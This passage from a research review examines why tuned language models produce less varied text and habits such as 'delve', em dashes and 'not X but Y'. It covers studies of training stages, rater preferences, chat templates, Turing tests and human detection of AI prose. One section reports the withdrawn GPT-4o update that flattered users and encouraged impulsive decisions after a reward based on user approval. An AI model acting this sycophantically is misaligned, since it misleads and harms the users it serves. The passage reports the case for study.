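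The stories also show that the apparent effect of tuning depends on how diversity is measured. By one estimate, the base model's 16 stories contained the equivalent of 6.9 completely different ones, while the finished Think and Instruct models' stories contained about 2.6. Diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 in the base model's stories to 0.20 in the Think model's, but variety of wording, measured by distinct word sequences, rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Some of that rise may come from the sampling temperature of 0.6, which is below the 1.0 recommended for the base model and may have made it repeat phrases.

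Some of the lost variety was mistakes, as in the programming test by Shypula and colleagues. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10 per cent of the loss remained on one set of programming problems, about 60 per cent on mathematics and 83 per cent on instructions with strict formatting rules. Stories and contested questions have no correct answer to filter by, so this check cannot separate useful from harmful narrowing there.

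### Which answers the model imitates

Other experiments confirm that supervised fine-tuning can reduce variety without any preference-tuning. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned a range of open models, three of which had only been pretrained, and found that their answers became less varied. They propose two causes. A model may neglect rare patterns in the examples, such as the one poem in fifty that does not rhyme, and it may forget some of what it learned in pretraining.

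Springer, Advani and colleagues, in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, similarly describe fine-tuning as pulling the model away from the variety of its pretraining text and towards a narrower set of examples. They found that the problem gets worse as models get larger. In reasoning tasks, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, found that fine-tuning made a model more likely to be right on its first attempt but less likely to be right at least once in many attempts, because it settled on one line of reasoning. Reinforcement learning afterwards did not reverse this.

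Preference-tuning could still contribute to the narrowing in these results, because the example answers often come from models that have already gone through it. Klypa and Cherednichenko used Alpaca, a popular dataset whose answers came from text-davinci-003. That model had been trained with RLHF, as had the GPT models behind some of the Olmo 3 examples.

If the narrowness comes from the examples, more varied examples should reduce it. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) tested this by varying how many models had written the fine-tuning data. Data from several models preserved more variety in the fine-tuned model's output, which supports the explanation that Karouzos and colleagues offered for Olmo 3.

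Fine-tuning does not have to narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares how often two answers from a model match with how often two answers from the population it should represent match. If two people asked to name a fruit agree 10 per cent of the time and two answers from a model agree 40 per cent of the time, the gap of 30 percentage points is a measure of mode collapse. A negative gap would mean that the model varies too much. Fine-tuning on examples from the target population brought the match rate closer to the population's in all four models tested, counting only the answers that the researchers could parse.

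### The chat template

Software wraps each request to a chat model in a template, a set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's answer should begin. These markers usually appear in every supervised fine-tuning example, so a model may learn to associate them with one way of answering.

Yun and colleagues tested the effect of the chat template on five tuned models without changing their parameters. They gave each model the same requests with its usual template and as a plain instruction. Across nine tasks, the plain instruction produced more varied answers in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For one set of short stories, it doubled the average distance in meaning between two of Llama 3's answers, from 0.19 to 0.38. Markers with invented names also reduced variety, as did the plain words "user" and "assistant". Raising the temperature increased variety less with the template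 than without it.

One of the five models was a version of Tülu 3 trained with supervised fine-tuning but no preference-tuning. The template made its answers less varied on eight of the nine tasks, so a model can develop this association without preference data. Its answers were also more varied than those of Meta's chat model, which started from a closely related base, on all nine tasks in both formats. This is consistent with preference-tuning narrowing output further, although the two models also learned from different example answers.

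The extra variety had a drawback. When every fine-tuning example uses a template, leaving it out later can stop the model from using some of what it learned. Yun and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a small Llama 3.2 model on the same examples with and without the template. The table shows the average distance in meaning between stories for the same prompt and the share of school mathematics problems the model solved.

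| Format in training | Format of the prompt | Distance between stories | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Template | 0.42 | 39% |
| Template | Plain instruction | 0.55 | 24% |
| Plain instruction | Plain instruction | 0.53 | 44% |

The version in the middle row was no better at mathematics than the untuned base model, which solved 26 per cent of the problems. Some of its variety may therefore have come from a return to the base model's behaviour. The version in the bottom row is better evidence, because it learned the task at least as well as the version with the template and still wrote more varied stories. On two other sets of stories, though, its advantage in variety was small (0.40 against 0.36, and 0.39 against 0.38).

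Even without the chat template, tuned models wrote less varied stories than base models when Peeperkorn and colleagues gave both the same plain text to complete. Adding the template usually reduced variety further. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models skip their written reasoning, accuracy fell on many tasks, but the variety of the final answers barely changed.

### Base and tuned models, word by word

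Two well-known experiments compare a base model with a fully tuned one, so they cannot separate the effects of each training stage. They do add detail about what changes and who is affected.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin and colleagues had Llama 2's chat version answer a question. At each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the preceding text, then checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. They sorted the tokens into three groups by rank, from the base model's first choices to tokens much further down its list. At most positions, the chat model's token was also the base model's first choice. The differences were mostly in stylistic words, such as transitional phrases, and in safety disclaimers.

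This supports the idea that tuning changes a model's style more than its knowledge, but the analysis probably understates the change in style. The base model always predicts the next token from the answer the chat model has written so far. Once that answer has opened with a cheerful greeting and introduced a list, even a base model will predict more of the same, so the analysis records a few changed tokens at the start and agreement afterwards. The base model might have written something quite different on its own.

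Comparing ranks also hides a loss of variety. Suppose the base model gives its most likely next word a probability of 30 per cent and the chat model gives the same word 99 per cent. The word ranks first in both models, so it counts as unchanged, even though the chance of any other word being chosen has fallen from 70 per cent to 1 per cent. Finding few changed tokens is therefore compatible with the near-certainty that janus found in text-davinci-002.

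Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, had people write argumentative essays alone, with suggestions from the base model GPT-3, or with suggestions from InstructGPT. Essays by different people became more alike with InstructGPT's help but not significantly so with GPT-3's. The added similarity came mainly from the text InstructGPT contributed, while the parts people wrote themselves were as varied as without its help.

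The GPT-3 control group rules out the possibility that every writing assistant makes essays more alike. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because InstructGPT had also gone through supervised fine-tuning on contractors' answers. Separating the two effects would have required testing a version with only the supervised fine-tuning.

### How much each stage contributes

The summarising experiment gives the strongest evidence that preference-tuning narrows output by itself, since people had written the example answers and the two models differed only in RLHF. But supervised fine-tuning accounted for the larger share of the narrowing in both Olmo 3 lines and in one of the two measurements of OLMo 2, so RLHF alone does not explain the narrowing in recent open models. Developers of closed models such as ChatGPT do not release the intermediate versions, so outsiders cannot tell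 whether the two stages contribute in the same proportions there.

The amount of variety lost at each stage differs between models. A stage can only remove variety that earlier stages have left, which is why DPO reduced variety by 23 points in Instruct but only 4 in Think. Some habits attributed to supervised fine-tuning may also have come from preference-tuning of the model that wrote the examples. Researchers could measure this indirect effect by fine-tuning one copy of a base model on human answers and another on a tuned model's answers to the same prompts, then giving both the same preference-tuning.

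A model learns what the template's markers mean during training, so the narrowing they trigger also comes from training and is not a separate share to add to the other two. The markers do determine how much of that narrowing appears in a particular answer.

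## Tracing particular habits, from "delve" to the em dash, to their causes

Measuring a model after each stage of training shows how much variety it has lost, but not why it favours "delve" and em dashes over, say, "look into" and semicolons. Many users infer the cause from the habit itself, attributing a favourite word to RLHF, to workers in a particular country, or to old books. Most habits fit several of these explanations equally well, so the useful evidence comes from cases where the explanations lead to different predictions.

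### Five explanations and their predictions

The people who compare answers may like the habit. If they choose answers containing "delve" slightly more often, preference-tuning will make the word more common. Typicality bias, a preference for familiar text, would be one such taste. The raters' dialect could also matter. Companies have hired many annotators (people paid to write or judge answers) in countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, and these annotators may favour words that are common in their own English.

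A habit could also come from a source other than raters. The web pages and books used in pretraining may contain a lot of it, or a developer may have fine-tuned the model on answers from another model that already had it. Or the developer may have chosen it because it suited the product.

| Explanation | Base model | Tuned model | Different companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' taste | About the human rate | Habit grows during preference-tuning | Similar habits if their raters have similar tastes |
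| Raters' dialect | About the human rate | Habit grows along with other features of the dialect | Similar habits if they recruit in the same places |
| Pretraining data | Already above the usual human rate | May keep, strengthen or lose the habit | Similar habits if they use similar data |
| Imitation of other models | Low at first, higher in newer models as chatbot text fills the web | Habit grows during supervised fine-tuning | Habit spreads from earlier models to later ones |
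| Product choice | About the human rate | Habit can appear or vanish between versions | Depends on each company's decisions |

Comparing a base model with its tuned version can therefore distinguish pretraining from the other explanations, but it cannot tell the others apart. Several explanations can also be true at once. If a model learned a habit by imitating another model, for example, the habit still needs an explanation in the model that had it first.

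### Do raters like "delve"?

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT “Delve” So Much?*, first identified words that ChatGPT overuses in scientific writing. They searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that became much more common between 2020 and 2024, and dropped those with an obvious reason to spread, such as "omicron". That left 50 words. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 write abstracts from summaries of real ones, and kept the 21 words that it also used more than people did. The list includes "delves", "underscores", "surpasses" and "emphasizing".

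ChatGPT used these words far more often than Wikipedia, news text or scientific abstracts from several fields did. The model therefore probably didn't just copy their frequency from its pretraining data, although outsiders don't know exactly what that data contained.

Juzek and Ward could not test ChatGPT's base model, so they used the base and chat versions of Llama 2. They gave both models 10,000 human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites of them, and measured how surprising each text was to each model. The human abstracts and the rewrites were almost equally surprising to the base model (1.62 and 1.63), but the rewrites were less surprising to the chat model (0.89, against 1.05 for the human abstracts).

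This is consistent with RLHF causing the overuse, because only the chat version had gone through it. But that version had also gone through supervised fine-tuning. And because the measurement covers whole abstracts, Juzek and Ward acknowledge that it may reflect ChatGPT's sentence structure as much as its vocabulary.

They then asked 201 people in India to compare pairs of abstracts and choose the one they preferred. ChatGPT wrote both abstracts in each pair for the same paper, one with at least three of the 21 words and one with none. In the 15 pairs where "delve" appeared in the first sentence, the raters preferred the abstract without the words about 58 per cent of the time. In the other 15 pairs, they preferred the abstract with the words about 52 per cent of the time, which is not distinguishable from chance in a sample this small.

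Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants recognised "delve" as a sign of AI text. The method may also have made the wordier abstracts worse, because ChatGPT had to include "surpasses" even when the word didn't fit the study.

A year later, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, imitated the collection of preference data more closely. First, they had the base and tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue about 9,900 abstracts. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the base model's text to 51.4 in the tuned model's, and "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. A few increases were accidental. "Radar" rose because some of the abstracts were about radar and only the tuned model stayed on the subject. But the comparison generally picked out real overuse, since 813 of the 814 words that the tuned model used significantly more than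 the base model were also significantly more common in its text than in the human-written endings.

The tuned model then wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. For 30 of the abstracts, Juzek and Ward paired a version that scored high on words from this list with one of similar length that scored low. They recruited 400 raters, 90 per cent of them in Africa and the rest in South-East Asia, because technology companies often hire annotators there. Nearly half failed attention checks, rushed or answered too few questions. The remaining raters made 4,039 choices and preferred the version with more of the words 52.4 per cent of the time.

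Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant (p < 0.01), but the evidence for a preference is weaker than that suggests. Their test wrongly treats the 4,039 choices as independent, when each person judged up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 judgements. The paper's second analysis allows for differences between raters and between pairs. It gives the same 52.4 per cent with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the result is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split (p ≈ 0.13). The paper reports a very large test statistic for this analysis, but that statistic compares 52.4 per cent with zero instead of with 50 per cent.

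If the preference is real, it can matter despite its small size. Under the formula for the RLHF optimum, a 52.4–47.6 preference between two texts that were equally likely before tuning becomes a probability split of about 72–28 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, the preferred text's share is well over 99 per cent.

Raters disliked the typical words in the first experiment and liked them in the second, but Juzek and Ward had removed from the second every text that contained any of the 21 best-known words, including "delve". If we leave out the pairs that opened with "delve" in the first experiment, the results are nearly the same, with 51.7 per cent in favour of the words in India and 52.4 per cent in the later sample. Both figures are compatible with a slight liking for this kind of vocabulary or no liking at all.

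Neither experiment found that raters like "delve" itself. In the second, raters chose the high-scoring version only 46.6 per cent of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word whose use grew most in the tuned Llama, and 54.5 per cent of the time when it didn't. Juzek and Ward noticed this only afterwards, and think the word may have stood out to raters as "delve" did. If so, raters today react to these words because they associate them with chatbots. Raters who worked before ChatGPT's release had no such association, so a new experiment cannot easily reproduce their choices. Their comparisons would be better evidence, but developers have kept much of this data private.

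### Which words were already overused before tuning?

Both studies relied partly on the researchers' judgement about which words to examine. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, replaced that judgement with a score a program can calculate for every word. They had base and tuned versions of six open model families finish 42,000 biomedical abstracts published before ChatGPT. The program took 50 consecutive tokens from each ending and checked which words appeared.

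Write H, B and I for the percentages of human, base-model and tuned-model samples that contain a word. The score is

the smaller of (I − H) and (I − B), minus (B − H) if the base model already overuses the word

Suppose a word appears in 10 per cent of human samples, 12 per cent of the base model's and 20 per cent of the tuned model's. The tuned model overuses the word by 10 points (I − H), of which 8 arose in tuning (I − B) and 2 were already present in the base model, so the score is 8 − 2 = 6. If the base model's figure were 18 per cent, the score would be 2 − 8 = −6, because most of the overuse would predate tuning.

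"Furthermore" scored 7.5 points on average, "additionally" 6.5, "highlight" 5.7 and "crucial" 5.2. People associate all four words with chatbots, and judging by these scores, tuning made them more common. Tuning cannot explain the overuse of "suggest", however. The tuned models used it in 9.3 percentage points more samples than people did, but the base models exceeded the human rate by 9.6 points.

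The way the researchers generated the text might explain the overuse. Their software always picked the most likely next token, so a word only slightly more likely than its alternatives could be chosen every time. If base models give "suggest" the highest probability of any verb after "these results", they will write it constantly even if they have learned its frequency correctly. A model can therefore overuse a word without any influence from raters, annotators or unusual training data.

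The score that Juzek and colleagues call a measure of preference learning also includes the effects of supervised fine-tuning, because the tuned models had gone through both. The open OLMo models would allow a better test, since anyone could count how often they use "furthermore" after each training stage. Juzek and colleagues suggest searching OLMo's published fine-tuning and preference data for the words that scored highest.

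### Did "delve" come from African annotators?

In 2024, Alex Hern of *The Guardian* suggested that chatbots use "delve" so often because the word is common in the English of the African workers who helped to train them. Annotators could pass on their own vocabulary by writing example answers for supervised fine-tuning. They could also pass on a word when choosing between a model's answers, by preferring those that contain it, but they may not prefer the words they use most often themselves.

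Juzek and Ward looked for the 21 overused words in comparable collections of English from many countries and found that they weren't especially frequent in any variety. This is only weak evidence against the conjecture, because most of the collections have about a million words and "delve" is rare everywhere.

In *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, Chooi (2026) used a natural experiment to look for a broader influence of Nigerian English. In March 2024, the data company Scale AI cut off Nigeria's access to its annotation platform, Remotasks. Meta had released Llama 2 eight months before the cutoff and released Llama 3.1 four months after it. If Nigerian annotators had worked on Llama 2 but not on Llama 3.1, only Llama 2 should have moved towards Nigerian English during tuning.

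Chooi had base and tuned versions of both models answer standard test questions, then counted how often each pair of neighbouring words appeared. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon distance between each model's counts and those in collections of Nigerian and American writing. The distance ranges from 0 (identical frequencies) to 1 (no word pairs in common).

| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from US English | How much closer to Nigerian |
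|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, tuned | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1, tuned | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

Both base models were closer to the Nigerian collection than to the American one, by the same amount. Tuning widened this gap for Llama 2 and slightly narrowed it for Llama 3.1, as the hypothesis predicts. But tuning also moved both models away from both kinds of English. Llama 2 became "more Nigerian" only in that it moved less far from the Nigerian collection than from the American one, and the effect is tiny compared with the distances themselves.

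It is also odd that the base models, which no annotator had yet influenced, were closer to Nigerian than to American writing. The most likely reason is that the two collections contain different kinds of text, perhaps with more formal prose in the Nigerian one. In that case, tuning may have made Llama 2 more formal. Chooi found that tuned Llama 2 favoured "it is" and "is not" where tuned Llama 3.1 favoured "it's a" and "it's not", and links Llama 2's preference to the prestige of formal English in Nigeria. Chooi also argues that if tuning made models more formal in general, Llama 3.1 would have changed in the same way. That rules out a universal effect of tuning, but Meta may have wanted a more conversational model in 2024 and changed its example answers or instructions accordingly.

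A more basic problem with the experiment is that there is no direct record of who rated Llama 2's answers. Chooi infers that Meta used Scale AI's Nigerian annotators because Scale AI is widely used in the industry and Meta later bought a large stake in it. The two models also differ in size and in many details of their training.

The counts for "delve" are, as Chooi says, too small for a firm conclusion either way. The Nigerian collection had 5 word pairs containing it among about 400,000, and the American one had 22 among about 7 million. The word was therefore about four times as common in the Nigerian text, but one or two writers who like it could account for all five instances. The count rose from 1 to 7 when Meta tuned Llama 2 and from 2 to 12 when it tuned Llama 3.1. Tuned Llama 3.1 used "delve" more than tuned Llama 2 did, although it probably had no Nigerian annotators, which if anything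 suggests that dialect isn't the cause.

### Em dashes

Em dashes are easier to count than dialect features, and models from different companies vary greatly in how often they use them. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve tuned models to write 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics. Each model wrote one set without restrictions and another with instructions to avoid markdown, the plain-text codes for headings, bold type and lists. The table gives em dashes per 1,000 words for some of the models.

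| Model | No restrictions | Told to avoid markdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Eight published human essays averaged 3.23 and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. Several models were close to the human average, and one human author used more dashes than any model. An em dash is therefore weak evidence that a machine wrote a text, even if some models overuse it.

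Freeburg also compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model used only 4 em dashes in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per 1,000, and the tuned version used none. If the four had fallen at random among the words of both versions, all of them would have landed in the base model's text about 5 per cent of the time. The tuned figure is more reliable than the base figure because the two tuned Llama models in the main test wrote about 40,000 words without an em dash. We can conclude only that this base model used few em dashes and that Meta's tuning did not add any.

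By contrast, GPT-4.1 used 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words in the shorter essays and 14.03 in a separate test with 5,000-word essays. Freeburg compares the 14.03 with Llama's 0.49 as evidence that OpenAI's tuning amplified a tendency that Meta's removed, but 10.62 is the fairer comparison because Llama's figure also comes from the shorter essays. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure how often GPT-4.1's base model uses em dashes, so we don't know how many tuning added.

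Freeburg traces the em dash habit to the large amount of markdown in pretraining data, where dashes of various kinds separate one unit from the next. When a model has to write plain prose, it drops headings and lists but keeps the em dash because it is also ordinary punctuation. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 behaved this way, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped nearly all their dashes when they had to avoid markdown. Freeburg attributes such differences to each company's tuning, and admits that this makes the theory hard to test, because tuning can be said to have amplified the tendency wherever dashes are common and suppressed it wherever they are rare.

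In *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke examined two other explanations. One of them, that models picked up the habit from their raters' dialect, fits the evidence poorly. Goedecke found about 0.2 em dashes per 1,000 words in a collection of Nigerian English, compared with published estimates of 2.5 to 2.75 for English in general. Nigerian annotators who favoured their own punctuation would therefore have made em dashes rarer.

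Goedecke favors the explanation that models picked up the em dash from old books. GPT-3.5 used few em dashes, and GPT-4o used about ten times as many. Between their releases, AI companies began scanning printed books to get more good text. Court filings show that Anthropic started in February 2024, and Goedecke assumes that OpenAI did something similar. Many of these books may date from the 19th century, when dashes were more common.

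The numbers do not support this as the main cause. According to the study Goedecke cites, dash use in English peaked around 1860 at about 3.5 per 1,000 words, roughly a third more than today. A model trained entirely on prose from 1860 would still use only a third as many dashes as GPT-4.1, unless something else amplified the habit. Goedecke calls the explanation largely speculation and wonders why models would reproduce the punctuation of *Moby-Dick* but none of its style.

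OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has given a much simpler answer. In an interview replayed in *The Em Dash*, an episode of the podcast 99% Invisible, he said that "a lot of users like em dashes, so we added more em dashes", and that there were now too many. That would make the habit a product choice based on users' taste. It fits the sudden increase after GPT-3.5 and the sharp drop by GPT-5.4. But 99% Invisible doubts that this is the whole story, and Altman did not describe how OpenAI added the dashes. His answer also doesn't explain why Anthropic's and DeepSeek's models use so many. Their users may have the same taste, or the models may have learned from ChatGPT's text.

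### "Not X but Y"

Readers also complain about sentences that reject one description before offering another, such as "this is not a setback but an opportunity". *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) compares language technology papers from 2019 and 2026 with papers that models wrote from the same titles and abstracts. The construction was far more common in 2026 than in 2019, and more common still in the model-written papers. Raters of preference data favoured it and open reward models gave it higher scores, so raters' taste is a plausible cause. Telling models to be honest also made it more common, so it may have more than one cause.

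Yet about half of the 2026 papers contained at least one use that annoyed a given reader. Readers and raters may disagree because a rater comparing two short answers may find one such contrast lively, while somebody who reads chatbot text all day finds the hundredth irritating. The construction is also often appropriate when people ask chatbots to explain differences. *Not X, but When* (2026), a study of the same habit in Mandarin, therefore examines whether each use suits its context, and likewise considers biased evaluators as a possible source. These studies do not settle how much of the habit comes from preference-tuning and how much was there before it.

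### Two habits that OpenAI traced itself

Developers can see the rewards and data that outsiders can only guess at. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions, and began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

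This account suggests that people's approval can shape a model's tone in ways the developer did not intend. The small group of users who tried the update before its release liked it, while OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the update combined several changes, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not report training a version that left out only the thumbs ratings, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

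OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a stranger but better-documented case, in which the company's models began often using goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 per cent and mentions of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

The first clue was that the goblins were concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT let users choose. "Nerdy", which came with instructions to be playful and unpretentious, produced only 2.5 per cent of all answers but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent per answer there as elsewhere. This alone doesn't show that training was the cause, because the instructions themselves might have brought out whimsical metaphors.

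OpenAI therefore compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it checked, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with those words higher. OpenAI also found that the habit had spread to the model's general style. As the words became more common under the Nerdy instructions during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions, although only the Nerdy answers earned this reward.

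The habit then spread through imitation, because OpenAI reuses models' answers as fine-tuning examples. In the examples for GPT-5.5, OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and unusually many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

The goblin habit came from a reward for playfulness that happened to favour one kind of joke, without anyone having to like goblins in particular. An outsider might well have blamed fantasy novels in the pretraining data. OpenAI has not published an experiment in which it retrained the same model without that reward, which would be the most direct proof. But it found the reward, observed the habit growing during training and located the examples that could pass it on. No study has traced "delve" or the em dash nearly as thoroughly.

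### From habit to cause

If a base model and its tuned version continue the same texts and only the tuned version has a habit, as with "nuanced" in Llama 3.2, we can safely conclude that tuning contributed to it. If the base model has the habit to the same degree, as with "suggest", tuning did not create it. None of the studies of overused words or em dashes tested a model between supervised fine-tuning and preference-tuning, so they cannot isolate the effect of preference-tuning. Even such a test might not be enough. GPT-5.5, for example, could pick up the goblin habit from fine-tuning examples that contained it because of an earlier model's reward.

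Experiments can show that raters have a certain preference, which makes it a possible cause, but they don't establish whether a particular company's reward model learned that preference or how strongly training amplified it. A word's frequency in a region is even weaker evidence, because we can't infer from it who judged a model's answers or which answers they chose.

Differences between companies' chatbots are more useful than similarities for finding the cause of a habit. A shared habit could come from similar raters, similar data or copying. But Meta also used preference-tuning, and its Llama models wrote tens of thousands of words without an em dash, so preference-tuning does not always produce em dashes. Their frequency must depend on what each company rewards or which examples it uses.

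We can learn little about uniformity in general from one habit, even if we explain that habit correctly. GPT-5.4 used about 87 per cent fewer em dashes than GPT-4.1, but its essays could still be just as similar to each other in structure and argument.

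## What human readers and detection software can tell

A program can count differences that no reader would notice. To find out whether tuned models' writing seems less human, researchers ask people to tell it apart from human writing, or run it through AI-text detectors, programs that estimate whether a model wrote a text. Experienced readers and the best detectors recognise the default style of chat models very reliably. People do much worse in short conversations with a model told to play a character, and detectors rarely flag text from base models.

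### Turing tests with and without a persona

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed testing machines by their ability to pass for people in written conversation. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) used his original arrangement, in which an interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine at the same time. Both try to seem human, and after five minutes the interrogator says which is the person. An interrogator guessing at random would mistake the machine for the person half the time.

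The players were 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, and the analysis covers 1,023 games. The table shows the percentage of games in which the interrogator judged the machine to be the person.

| System | Minimal instructions | With a persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | not tested |

ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23 per cent. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 with minimal instructions did significantly better than that.

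The minimal instructions told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it the rules of the game and some recent news. The persona added a character, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4.5's score doubled with the persona, and since the model was the same in both cases, training cannot explain the difference. A tuned model can evidently write in a voice that people accept as human, but it doesn't do so by default, even when told to seem human. Bergen makes the same point in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, saying that the models can appear human-like but are less able to work out what that requires.

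Other personas might do less well, because Jones and Bergen chose this one after it did best in a preliminary test of five prompts. With the minimal instructions, GPT-4.5 passed for human in 28 per cent of its games with undergraduates and 42 per cent of those with online workers. The 42 per cent is not significantly below 50 per cent, but with only 76 games the true rate could be anywhere from about 31 to 53 per cent, so it is weak evidence that the online workers couldn't tell GPT-4.5 from a person.

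In a later test, 205 people had to talk for a full 15 minutes. Interrogators took GPT-5 for the person in 59 per cent of games, Llama 3.1 in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. Even with the extra time, they couldn't reliably pick out the two language models. But both models used the persona, so the test doesn't show whether GPT-5's default voice is more human than GPT-4.5's.

Jones and Bergen suggest that a model can pass for human more often than real people do because interrogators compare each partner with their own idea of how people and chatbots behave. When interrogators explained their verdicts, they mentioned style of language most often (27 per cent of reasons), followed by how the conversation flowed (23 per cent). Some took ELIZA for the person because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of a chatbot. So seeming human in this test partly means not sounding like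 ChatGPT. The comparison was also slightly unfair to the human players, because the model had been told to play an introvert who uses slang and they had not.

People are often mistaken for machines, too. *Who are you?* (2026) summarises an earlier test by the same researchers in which each interrogator talked to only one partner. Interrogators judged human partners to be human 66 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 with its best prompt 49.7 per cent of the time. GPT-4 therefore fell short of the human rate, although its score would look like a pass without that comparison.

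Two other tests are much smaller. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 36 games in Finnish, in which the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The researchers thought Finnish language and culture would be hard to imitate, so they had predicted that judges would do better than chance. With so few games, though, the judges' true accuracy could be between about a third and two-thirds. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 models into group discussions in which everyone both talked and judged, and some participants mistook models for people.

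### Who can recognise a machine-written article?

A five-minute chat contains little text, and Jones and Bergen limited each message to 300 characters. Articles give readers more text to judge. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer collected 150 non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. For each one, a model wrote a counterpart with the same title, subtitle and approximate length. Freelance readers then judged the articles one at a time, without knowing which were paired.

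Four of the readers never used language models or didn't use them for writing. They flagged 57 per cent of GPT-4o's articles as machine-written, but also 52 per cent of the human ones, so they were barely better than guessing. They still rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5. Five other readers, who often used models to write or edit, flagged 93 per cent of GPT-4o's articles and only 3 per cent of the human ones.

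These five readers then judged articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by o1-pro, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. Some articles had also been paraphrased, and for others the model was told to avoid the clues the readers had listed. Across all 300 articles, the readers' majority verdict was wrong once.

Experience seems to matter a great deal here, but in the Turing tests, people who often used chatbots were no more accurate than others. This could be because an article is longer than a few chat messages, and because the persona removed much of the style that an experienced user would recognise. It could also be because the five readers worked on model-written prose, which is better practice than everyday chatbot use. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), ordinary readers judging single tweets were right only 61 per cent of the time, and 54 per cent after the researchers fine-tuned the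 model.

A sample of five readers is not enough to show how common this skill is, especially since Russell and colleagues first found one nearly perfect reader and then recruited four more with a similar background. One of the five flagged nearly all the articles by GPT-4o and Claude as AI-written, but only 5 of the 30 by o1-pro and none of another 30 that o1-pro wrote with instructions to avoid the known clues. This reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both often. The majority vote hides such failures because the readers relied on different clues.

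The table shows how often the five readers' explanations mentioned each kind of clue, whether or not the verdict was right.

| Clue | Share of explanations | What the readers took as a sign of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53% | Words such as "crucial" and "testament" |
| Sentence structure | 36% | "Not only … but also", and examples in threes |
| Grammar and punctuation | 25% | Perfect grammar, with no dashes or ellipses |
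| Originality | 24% | Safe writing without humour or surprises |
| Quotations | 22% | Speakers who all sound like the article |
| Clarity | 20% | Too much explanation |

The readers noticed many of the same habits that researchers found by counting words and constructions. Such clues go out of date quickly, as the entry for punctuation shows. In early 2025, these readers took dashes as a sign of a human author. A few months later OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which used about three times as many em dashes as the human essayists in Freeburg's test. Vocabulary sometimes misled the readers. It came up in 31 per cent of their explanations for wrongly flagging a human article, usually because a journalist had written "delve" or "crucial".

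One reader noticed that the models kept reusing the same names. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63 per cent of GPT-4o's articles and 70 per cent of Claude's, although the articles covered many different subjects and the models come from rival companies. These figures probably exaggerate the similarity between the models, because the researchers set the temperature to 0, where a name that is only slightly more likely than others can appear repeatedly.

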